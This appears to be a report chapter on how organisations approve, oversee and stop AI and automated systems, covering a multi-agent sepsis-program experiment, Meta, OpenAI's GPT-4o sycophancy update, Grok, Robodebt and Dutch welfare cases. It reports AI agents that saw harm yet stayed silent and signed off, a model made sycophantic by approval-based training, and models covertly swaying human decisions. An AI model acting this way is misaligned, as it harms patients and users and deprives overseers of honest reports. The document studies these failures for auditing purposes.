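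In the main test, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the test measured which goal the agents sacrificed. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

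Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies that resemble ordinary approval rules. In one set of trials, no coder could finish a piece of work until a dedicated partner, another coder or the manager had approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every coder personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either, and neither did requiring coders to escalate concerns to the manager.

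In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any coder's files. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents on all five models. Having a safety lead alone was the next most reliable remedy, but it gave uneven results on two models.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did discover it. Some agents saw the harm, said nothing and signed off. Across the five models, single agents outscored teams by an average of 24 points, but by only 4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. This is good evidence for diffusion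 of responsibility, though not proof, because the researchers didn't assign those behaviours at random.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 to 17 points. The same behaviours explained about a sixth of it, and that share was not statistically significant. The combined remedy again worked best, but for one model it closed only part of the gap.

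The remedy warrants caution for two reasons. First, safety and cost conflicted by design, so a better safety score usually came from treating more patients at greater expense rather than from building a better program. Second, AI agents have no careers or bosses to worry about, so a human safety lead with the same powers might use them less. Still, based on the comparison, auditors of human approval chains could ask whether anyone both examines the whole system and has the authority to fix any part of it.

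### Several departments approve Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots. Reuters obtained it and reported on it in August 2025 (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

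If the passages really were mistakes, each department may have read the document for its own concerns and left the rest to others. The published account doesn't show who read what. Internal messages about Meta's companion chatbots suggest a different problem, in which staff noticed risks but were overruled. New Mexico's attorney general filed the messages in a lawsuit against the company, and they became public in January 2026. According to a Reuters report published by DZRH News, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Meta's head of child safety policy objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic chatbots that portrayed minors. That March, another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

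The filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed to passages that described him as wanting explicit chatbots kept away from younger users and opposing romantic chatbots that portrayed minors.

The power to overrule matters more than the number of reviewers. If the three attentive reviewers from the earlier example catch 97.3% of faults but an executive overrules half of their objections, about 51% of faults get through. Adding reviewers can never bring that figure below 50%.

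Meta made several changes over the following year:

- In August 2025 it began retraining its chatbots with extra safeguards, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. It left unrevised some other passages that Reuters had questioned, and declined to share the new version of the standards.
- In October it promised controls that would let parents block their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, as Mosseri and Wang (2025), two Meta executives, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*.
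- In January 2026 it said that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready.
- In October 2026 it added supervision to its Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, as Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

These changes affect what teenagers and parents can do. None of them alters who approves the standards or who can overrule the safety staff.

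### Approvers who see only favourable evidence

The three-reviewer calculation assumes that each reviewer has a separate chance of finding every fault, which is false when they all read the same file. Suppose 20% of faults leave no trace in the file because nobody ran the test that would reveal them. A reviewer who catches 70% of all faults must then be catching 87.5% of the visible ones. Three such reviewers miss almost none of the visible faults but all of the hidden ones, so together they miss about 20% of all faults, not 2.7%. If each reviewer relaxes and catches only 40% of all faults, the three together miss 30%, the same as one attentive reviewer.

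OpenAI had this kind of problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update got through.

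The company had four kinds of evidence before the launch. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Experts also spent time talking to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

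The people who decided had a warning from testers, but it was only an impression and the numbers were good, so they launched. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision and that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

The good test results were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's A/B tests use the same kind of rating as a measure of success, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on them whether or not its answers were good for people. OpenAI had also tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it suspects that combining them caused the problem.

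Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and its tendency to deceive, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The first promise addresses the failure most directly, because it gives testers' concerns some formal weight. But OpenAI didn't say who had made the decision or who would have the power to refuse next time. An auditor would look for a later launch that the new rule had delayed.

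Unfavourable evidence can also fail to influence the people at the top, as happened with early legal advice against Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. AI could also mislead approvers, who increasingly use it to prepare and summarise the material they read. Barrett and colleagues point out that in one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. If a model helps to write the file on its own safety, approvers need some evidence produced without its help.

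### Approval that someone can bypass

Even careful approvers with good evidence can't stop a change that never reaches them. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt contains standing instructions that shape all of a chatbot's answers. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions.

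Two days later, xAI said in a statement quoted by Neowin that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* observes that the company also did not explain how someone could get such extensive access without anyone noticing at first.

A similar incident had occurred in February, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved prompt change. Blaming the employee did not explain why one person could make the change alone.

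After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts, added checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and promised a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. These reforms were more useful than a reprimand because they made it harder to bypass review and easier to spot a bypass. But they didn't cover every way a bad change could reach users. In July, Grok produced abusive posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the fault to an update elsewhere in the code that had reactivated old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code and restructured the system.

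A change can bypass full review without anyone breaking a rule. Many organisations review small changes more lightly, so it matters who decides that a change is small. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there was no such thing as a small launch. Barrett and colleagues give the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

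Organisations may often bypass their approval chains. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports a US survey by the consultancy EY, which found that 47% of people who make decisions about AI knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy it faster. EY sells advice on AI governance, and the figure could include anything from a skipped form to a concealed launch. An auditor can get firmer evidence by checking whether each recorded change to the running system has a matching approval, since any change without one bypassed the chain.

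### Approval to stop but not to continue

Extra approvers make it harder to release a faulty system, but they can also make it harder to stop one. Suppose the same three attentive reviewers must all agree before anyone switches off a running system. Each recognises a fault 70% of the time, so all three recognise it only 34% of the time, and the system stays in use the other 66%. If they become less attentive and each recognises a fault only 40% of the time, they agree to stop the system just 6% of the time.

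An AI system can also keep harming people while staff wait for permission to suspend it. If a welfare agency's software wrongly refuses 40 people a day and only a committee that meets monthly can suspend it, an official who discovers the error will wait about 15 days on average. In that time, the software will wrongly refuse another 600 people, and nobody has to approve the refusals for them to continue. Rules that make each override burdensome add to the problem, because staff then correct fewer cases while they wait.

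Requiring approval to stop also shifts the burden of proof onto the people who want to stop. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying in the cold. They later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove it safe. The evidence on how the seals performed in the cold was incomplete, which would normally have been a reason to wait but that night counted in favour of launching.

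OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows how quickly a company can act when the right people agree. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Acting this quickly depends partly on having an older version ready to use. It also depends on somebody having stop authority, the recognised power to pause or withdraw a system without first getting permission.

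Giving people the authority to stop an AI system also creates risks. A doctor who switches off a useful diagnostic tool because of a false alarm may harm patients, and a manager could pause a rival's project out of spite. An organisation can limit these risks by letting a named person pause the system immediately and requiring a prompt review to decide whether it restarts.

Another remedy is to let approvals expire. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state how long a safety case remains valid and which changes to the model or its use would invalidate it sooner. Once an approval lapses, people who want to keep the system running have to make the case for it again. This works only if they bring new evidence, such as complaints and errors since release. Otherwise reviewers are relying on whoever approved the system the first time.

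## How do budgets, promotions and politics shape decisions about AI systems?

The people who gain from an AI system seldom suffer from its mistakes. A welfare agency that sends a wrong debt notice may record the money as a saving, while the recipient has to find old payslips to disprove the debt. The manager who launched the system may have moved to a better job by the time anyone adds up the errors.

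People also tend to soften bad news as they pass it up an organisation. For example, a caseworker might meet a family wrongly told it owes money, while her manager reads about a rise in complaints and the head of the agency hears that savings are on target. Each of them has a reason to soften the news, especially if a superior has already promised results.

### Budget, career and political incentives

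A budget incentive arises when an organisation counts on money from a system before it has evidence that the system works. An auditor can check whether the budget included savings before there were any test results, and whether the forecast subtracts the cost of errors. The auditor can also ask what the organisation would have to cut without those savings. Managers under this pressure tend to keep the target fixed and look for a method or legal argument that lets them meet it.

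Career incentives shape individuals' decisions about AI systems. Engineers may win promotion for launching products but not for delaying them, and an agency head on a short contract may hesitate to disappoint a minister. Following a system can also protect someone's reputation, as when a judge relies on a risk score to avoid blame for a decision. Auditors can check promotion criteria, bonus rules and performance reviews, and find out what happened to the careers of people who objected.

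Public commitments create political incentives, such as when a minister pledges to catch welfare cheats or a chief executive announces a launch date. Auditors can find what the leader promised, and when, in speeches and briefing notes. If staff prepare a reply to critics before checking whether the critics are right, that suggests the incentive is influencing their decisions.

### Robodebt

All three incentives shaped Robodebt, which Australia's government ran from 2015 to 2019 to pursue welfare recipients who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) obtained more than 958,000 documents about it. The overview of the commission's findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

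Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. When this total didn't match the income a person had declared, the system prompted them to explain the difference online. It then averaged the employer's figure over the period and treated the result as their fortnightly income, unless they replied and showed otherwise.

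Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight. If each dollar above A$100 a fortnight reduced her benefit by 50 cents, it would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights and bill her for A$2,600 that she didn't owe. The department could then add a 10% penalty.

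Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year and could ask employers for exact dates and amounts. In late 2016, the new system began sending 20,000 notices a week.

#### Savings first, legality later

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces through emails how officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, estimated the savings before anyone had settled whether the method was legal. In November 2014 Mark Withnell, a general manager in the department, wrote that savings over four years would "likely approach $1b". By January the estimate was A$1.2 billion, and a draft brief to ministers described this as more than enough to pay for all the department's other proposals.

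Averaging also raised the forecast savings. According to an analysis from December 2014, averaging increased debts by 13.06%. If the same proportion applied to the whole A$1.2 billion in expected savings, about A$139 million of it came from averaging.

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. Two of its officials later testified that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they didn't let their colleagues at Human Services know. The department did ask its own experts for advice, and the documents show what became of their warning:

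| Date | Document | Position on averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2014 | Policy advice within Social Services | It "does not accord with legislation", and no one could defend the debts in court |
| 18 December 2014 | Legal advice within Social Services | Debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework" |
| 15 January 2015 | Draft brief from Human Services to ministers | It would need a change of policy and possibly of the law |
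| 12 February 2015 | Formal brief to ministers | Social Services had advised that the law would have to change |
| By 3 March 2015 | Proposal for Cabinet | No mention of averaging; no legislation required |

The warning was clearer in February than in January, and then it disappeared. On 20 February Scott Morrison, the social services minister, agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes to the law. Eleven days later they had a proposal that supposedly needed no legal changes, and a Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

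To change the law, Parliament would have had to rewrite the rules under which people had claimed benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought politicians and the public would have resisted this. Morrison had told an interviewer in January that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". But no official who gave evidence to the anti-corruption investigation said he had asked them to avoid legislation. Officials may have tried to give him what they thought he wanted, and the Royal Commission remarked on how far public servants went to oblige ministers who wanted savings.

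#### Staff who objected

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people responded when the department contacted them, so it could have expected to use averaging on most of the others. The department launched the full system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averages.

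That month Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, emailed staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, replied that Campbell was being misled. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor then met senior officials, who told her they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July, convinced that nothing would change. The public service union said that managers ignored or silenced many front-line workers who raised concerns, and threatened some of them. In submissions described by Johnson (2023), staff who withheld their names for fear of repercussions wrote that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal.

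The Royal Commission found that Campbell repeatedly showed no interest in hearing about problems, according to The Northern Daily Leader. She was more interested in whether critical interviews might yield a "good line for us to use in the future". Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, partly blames the silence on agency heads' move from permanent posts to five-year terms. He thinks this makes them and the executives below them less willing to give ministers unwelcome advice.

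The departments also avoided receiving bad news in a form that would have forced them to act:

- In early 2017 a Social Services lawyer advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, without citing any legislation or case. The Royal Commission found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced this advice. The department gave it to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, but produced the contrary advice from 2014 only when he pressed for it.
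- Members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because an average couldn't prove what a person had earned. Human Services corrected those cases, didn't appeal and carried on averaging.
- The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report, but the government never took delivery of it.
- In August 2018 outside solicitors sent a draft opinion that the law did not allow averaging. Nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

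An auditor can look for unresolved issues like this without knowing anyone's motives. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averages alone could not prove a debt, and two months later the government announced that it would stop relying on them. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to the Royal Commission's totals (InQueensland, 2023). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

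#### Findings against senior officials

The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading but stayed silent, aware that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the savings depended on averaging. It referred Campbell, Morrison and four other officials to the anti-corruption commission.

In 2024 the public service commissioner found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times, according to The New Daily (2024). These breaches included failing to seek legal advice and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme. He found 13 breaches by her successor, Renée Leon. Leon replied that when ministers delayed, she had ordered an end to averaging, and that the government terminated her appointment soon afterwards.

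The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate (SBS, *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*) but later reversed that decision. In March 2026 it found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Campbell, Morrison and the other two of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), this ended the last of the investigations that followed from the Royal Commission.

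The two commissions disagree about whether officials believed that legislation was no longer needed. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that some officials honestly did, because staff had occasionally used averaging under the old manual system. It also found that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission, and the Cabinet committee worked mainly from summaries.

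But even the more lenient investigation found the organisation at fault. It attributed Withnell's conduct to ignorance of welfare law, failure to involve the department's lawyers, an unrealistic timetable and "unreasonable pressure" from a deputy secretary. An incentive can therefore distort a decision even if most of the people involved are honest.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the way the government funded fraud control gave the tax authority a budget incentive to find fraud. The authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013 journalists revealed that Bulgarian gangs had claimed benefits using false addresses, and politicians promised a crackdown. The authority expanded its anti-fraud work under a business case that relied on recovered money to cover the cost of the extra staff, so finding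 little fraud would have left a budget shortfall.

*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a report by a Dutch parliamentary committee, described the results. A special team investigated childcare agencies and often stopped the allowances of all the parents who used a suspect agency, without establishing that each parent had done something wrong. Parents who couldn't account for a small part of their costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

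The authority used a self-learning risk model to score applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. The model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. But the model was only one way families came under suspicion, and the repayment rule would have been just as harsh if the selection had been fair.

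In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the authority, wrote an internal memo about one of these investigations, which had affected about 300 families. She concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in autumn 2020. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Palmen later became the junior minister responsible for compensating the families.

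Incentives were only part of what went wrong. The Council of State, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, upheld the rule requiring full repayment until October 2019, so officials who applied it could point to case law. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. An auditor who examined only the tax authority's business case would have found a serious conflict of interest but missed the legislation and rulings that made it so harmful.

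### What people who build AI say about their employers

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal became public because they harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Interviews with AI practitioners can reveal pressures in organisations that have had no such scandal, although the findings depend on what people choose to disclose.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many worked on fairness or safety voluntarily and without recognition, because their formal targets didn't include it. Organisations often acted only under outside pressure, such as alarming media coverage. Some had tried to correct their incentives, but the new ones were so rigid that they demotivated people.

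In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and couldn't easily express their work in the numbers that determined company goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising a problem was therefore personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

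For *It's about Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, not only ethics specialists, and interviewed 21. People could identify concerns without a checklist but had most difficulty acting on them. Some kept quiet because they needed the income or had a visa tied to the job, while others feared that future employers would blacklist them. A strict hierarchy discouraged objections, and for some people a friendly workplace did too. Some found it easier to escalate a concern when they worked remotely and had fewer social ties to their colleagues. Dismissals and secrecy agreements at AI companies can add to these pressures.

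The more recent literature describes much the same problems. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), reviewed earlier research and identified four barriers:

- Developers regard technology as neutral and so don't feel responsible for how others use it.
- Employees lack the power to act on their concerns.
- Companies divide the work into separate modules, so that each person assumes the harm is someone else's to deal with.
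- The culture rewards growth and quick releases. At start-ups, for example, developers put off ethical questions because they were "developing a prototype", although early versions shape the final product.

Ruster argues that technical tools such as bias-detection software can't overcome these barriers by themselves, because they don't change an organisation's purpose or incentives. Companies had similar trouble long before AI. She cites a study of large American firms in the 1990s, which found that most had adopted inexpensive ethics policies but that the firms varied widely in whether they put those policies into practice.

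*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, finds that companies have created more dedicated responsible AI posts since 2024. But leaders still tend to direct hiring towards products, and the people in the new posts report burnout from taking on work beyond their formal roles. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners from different industries describe workplaces that reward speed and measurable performance over sustained thought about ethics.

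*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations, all of which had public commitments, governance frameworks and ethics initiatives. None openly rejected responsible AI, but incentives, lines of authority and competition could still push it aside. The comparison can't show how much competition contributed, however, because all four organisations faced competitive pressure.

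These studies also share a bias, because people whose job is to raise concerns are more likely than others to notice when colleagues ignore them, and few of the studies include product managers' accounts. The interviews don't establish that the resulting products did more harm, but they help an auditor decide which records to request. Promotion criteria and staffing levels would be a good start.

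### When does pressure become distortion?

Delaying an AI system can also harm people. If a tool would correctly identify 50 sick children a month whom doctors currently miss, a six-month review would leave 300 children undiagnosed. Even Robodebt began with a real problem. In November 2014 Human Services had matches for about 260,000 people from the latest tax year, but enough staff to review only about 30,000. Some of the people it could not review had probably been overpaid, and a government is entitled to recover public money. Voters also elect ministers to set priorities, and a public service that resisted every deadline would not be doing its job.

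Ordinary pressure affects how fast people work and which tasks they do first. It becomes distortion when it changes what decision-makers learn about the risks, or leads people to accept reasons they would otherwise reject. Several kinds of evidence can help an auditor to tell the two apart:

- **An obstacle disappears but the plan stays the same.** Between February and March 2015, Robodebt supposedly stopped needing new legislation. Yet officials still planned 866,857 reviews, and the forecast savings fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. If they had really removed averaging, both figures should have changed much more.
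- **The organisation treats good and bad news differently.** It finalises and circulates favourable advice, but leaves unfavourable advice in draft.
- **Reviewers have too little time to object.** In January 2017 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had four days to review the Robodebt website instead of four weeks. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, it warned that no one should portray its involvement as an endorsement.
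- **Leaders make claims that they have reason to doubt.** The Royal Commission accepted that ministers support government policy in public, but found that Stuart Robert, one of the ministers who defended the scheme, had cited statistics that he knew could not be right. Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, quoted the finding in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

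A manager who launches a system early may be under heavy pressure. But if she records the main objection, explains why the benefits outweigh it and sets an error rate at which she will stop, she hasn't hidden anything. Her superiors can disagree with her because they have the same facts.

No single sign is conclusive, because lawyers can leave opinions in draft for innocent reasons and officials can change their minds. An auditor can compare several projects to see whether the unfinished opinions are mostly the unwelcome ones, or ask what new fact changed an official's mind.

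The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended two changes that would make such checks easier. Officials should attach any legal advice about the need for legislation to the budget proposals ministers receive, and should give the finance department the assumptions and data behind expected savings. The government says it has implemented the first change. Under that rule, Cabinet would have received the 2014 warning with the proposal, whatever the officials who wrote the proposal believed.

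## What stops staff from overriding an AI system?

Most organisations that use AI for serious decisions let staff override it by replacing its output with their own decision. Staff may still accept an output they doubt because overriding it takes longer, needs a supervisor's approval, hurts their performance figures or exposes them to blame if they are wrong. The evidence for these barriers is uneven. Researchers have measured how Kentucky judges respond when a recommendation shields them from blame, and how often child welfare staff in Pennsylvania depart from scores that are wrong. Most evidence on paperwork and performance targets comes from internal documents and testimony.

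### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively. Suppose a welfare caseworker reviews fraud alerts raised by software. She needs:

- **Causal power.** She can change what happens to the claimant. A button that sends a note nobody reads is only a "pseudo-option".
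- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the case, the software and the effects of stepping in to recognise when she should.
- **Self-control.** She can keep her attention on the work and carry out what she decides. Exhaustion and monotony both make this harder.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk of harm. A second role can conflict with this, for instance if she is also responsible for meeting a savings target.

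Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, an agency can't fairly blame its caseworker for mistakes it denied her the power or information to correct.

An organisation can unintentionally take away its staff's power to intervene. In October 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, introduced Helios, a system for border watch-lists. Previously a dedicated team had corrected wrong records in real time. Under Helios only the owner of the original data could do so, and border staff had no dedicated way to report errors. The Home Office also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. Over ten days they sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer make the changes. These details come from *Home Office reprimanded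 after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO doesn't describe Helios as AI, but staff who oversee an AI system could just as easily find that their corrections have no effect.

Staff sometimes have the power to intervene but find it impractical to use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the overseer's capability from the feasibility of intervening. Capability includes authority, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation. Feasibility depends on how much effort an intervention takes, how often one is needed, its financial cost and any harm to reputation. The doctor in the earlier example had the authority to intervene, but she had four minutes for each patient and had to write a page whenever she disagreed with the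 software, so intervening was seldom feasible.

People avoid emergency stops because shutting down and restarting a system can be slow and expensive. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes temporary interventions, after which the system resumes by itself. It gives the example of lorry drivers who switch off their automatic brakes because they react to cars joining the motorway, and then forget to switch them back on. A button that suspended the brakes briefly would be safer. For decisions about individual cases, the equivalent is to reject or change one output and leave the system running.

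Herrmann also argues that many employees will reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages them. This is plausible, but neither he nor Gaube and colleagues measured whether their proposals helped staff catch more errors. Herrmann says nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface of the kind he describes, so there is little to test.

### What EU law requires

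The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in hiring, welfare, policing and migration. Article 14 mainly concerns developers, which the Act calls providers. They must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

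Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

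These rules cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well, but they cover feasibility and intentions less fully. Neither article mentions performance targets or the work an override takes. The word "support" might cover some of this, but a deployer could arguably comply by appointing a trained and authorised reviewer whose bonus depends on agreeing with the software.

The duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but a new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including those named above (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Some other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also says the Act will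 take full effect in 2028. The oversight requirements themselves are unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

### Unequal paperwork

The AI Act doesn't bind the Home Office, which uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration enforcement. IPIC uses fixed rules, not machine learning. Staff use its recommendations for work such as preparing people's removal from the UK, tracing those who have lost contact with the authorities, and deciding who should report to officials digitally. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation, or puts it on hold.

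The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training manuals through freedom of information requests. According to its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), every version of IPIC requires a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. In several versions, including the one for removals, a caseworker has 20 days to change a rejection but only 5 to change an acceptance, even though wrongly accepting a recommendation is more likely to harm the person concerned than wrongly rejecting one.

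Accounts differ on how much paperwork a rejection requires. Asian Lite (2024) reports that officials who reject a proposed removal must tick boxes and write an explanation. Privacy International's later submission describes a lighter process, with an optional comment box and a drop-down menu of reasons that includes "reason not listed". The caseworker must also update other Home Office systems so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. But accepting also takes some work, because staff must enter the action in the main casework system before it takes effect. The difference in effort could therefore be small, although a small difference can matter to someone with a long queue of cases.

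Nobody has published a measurement of how much having to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation deters staff from doing so. Privacy International cites a Home Office evaluation of the IPIC pilot, which recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. This could mean that caseworkers were accepting recommendations without checking them properly, or that the recommendations had improved. To find out, the Home Office could require reasons for rejections in half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare how often each half rejected similar recommendations.

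The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepts that staff receive this encouragement and that IPIC does not make decisions automatically. However, the ICO was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the manuals, and it did not test how caseworkers behave. The Home Office's answer also leaves open whether staff have targets for how many cases they process. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs", but gives no figures. A caseworker with a daily quota would have a reason to choose whichever option was quicker, even if nobody counted how many recommendations she accepted.

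Privacy International filed its complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. It argues that human review of IPIC is too superficial to be meaningful under data protection law, and asks the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the software. The ICO opened an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, but does not appear to have published a decision. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC in October 2026 among the tools the immigration system was using or trying out.

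### Supervisor sign-off

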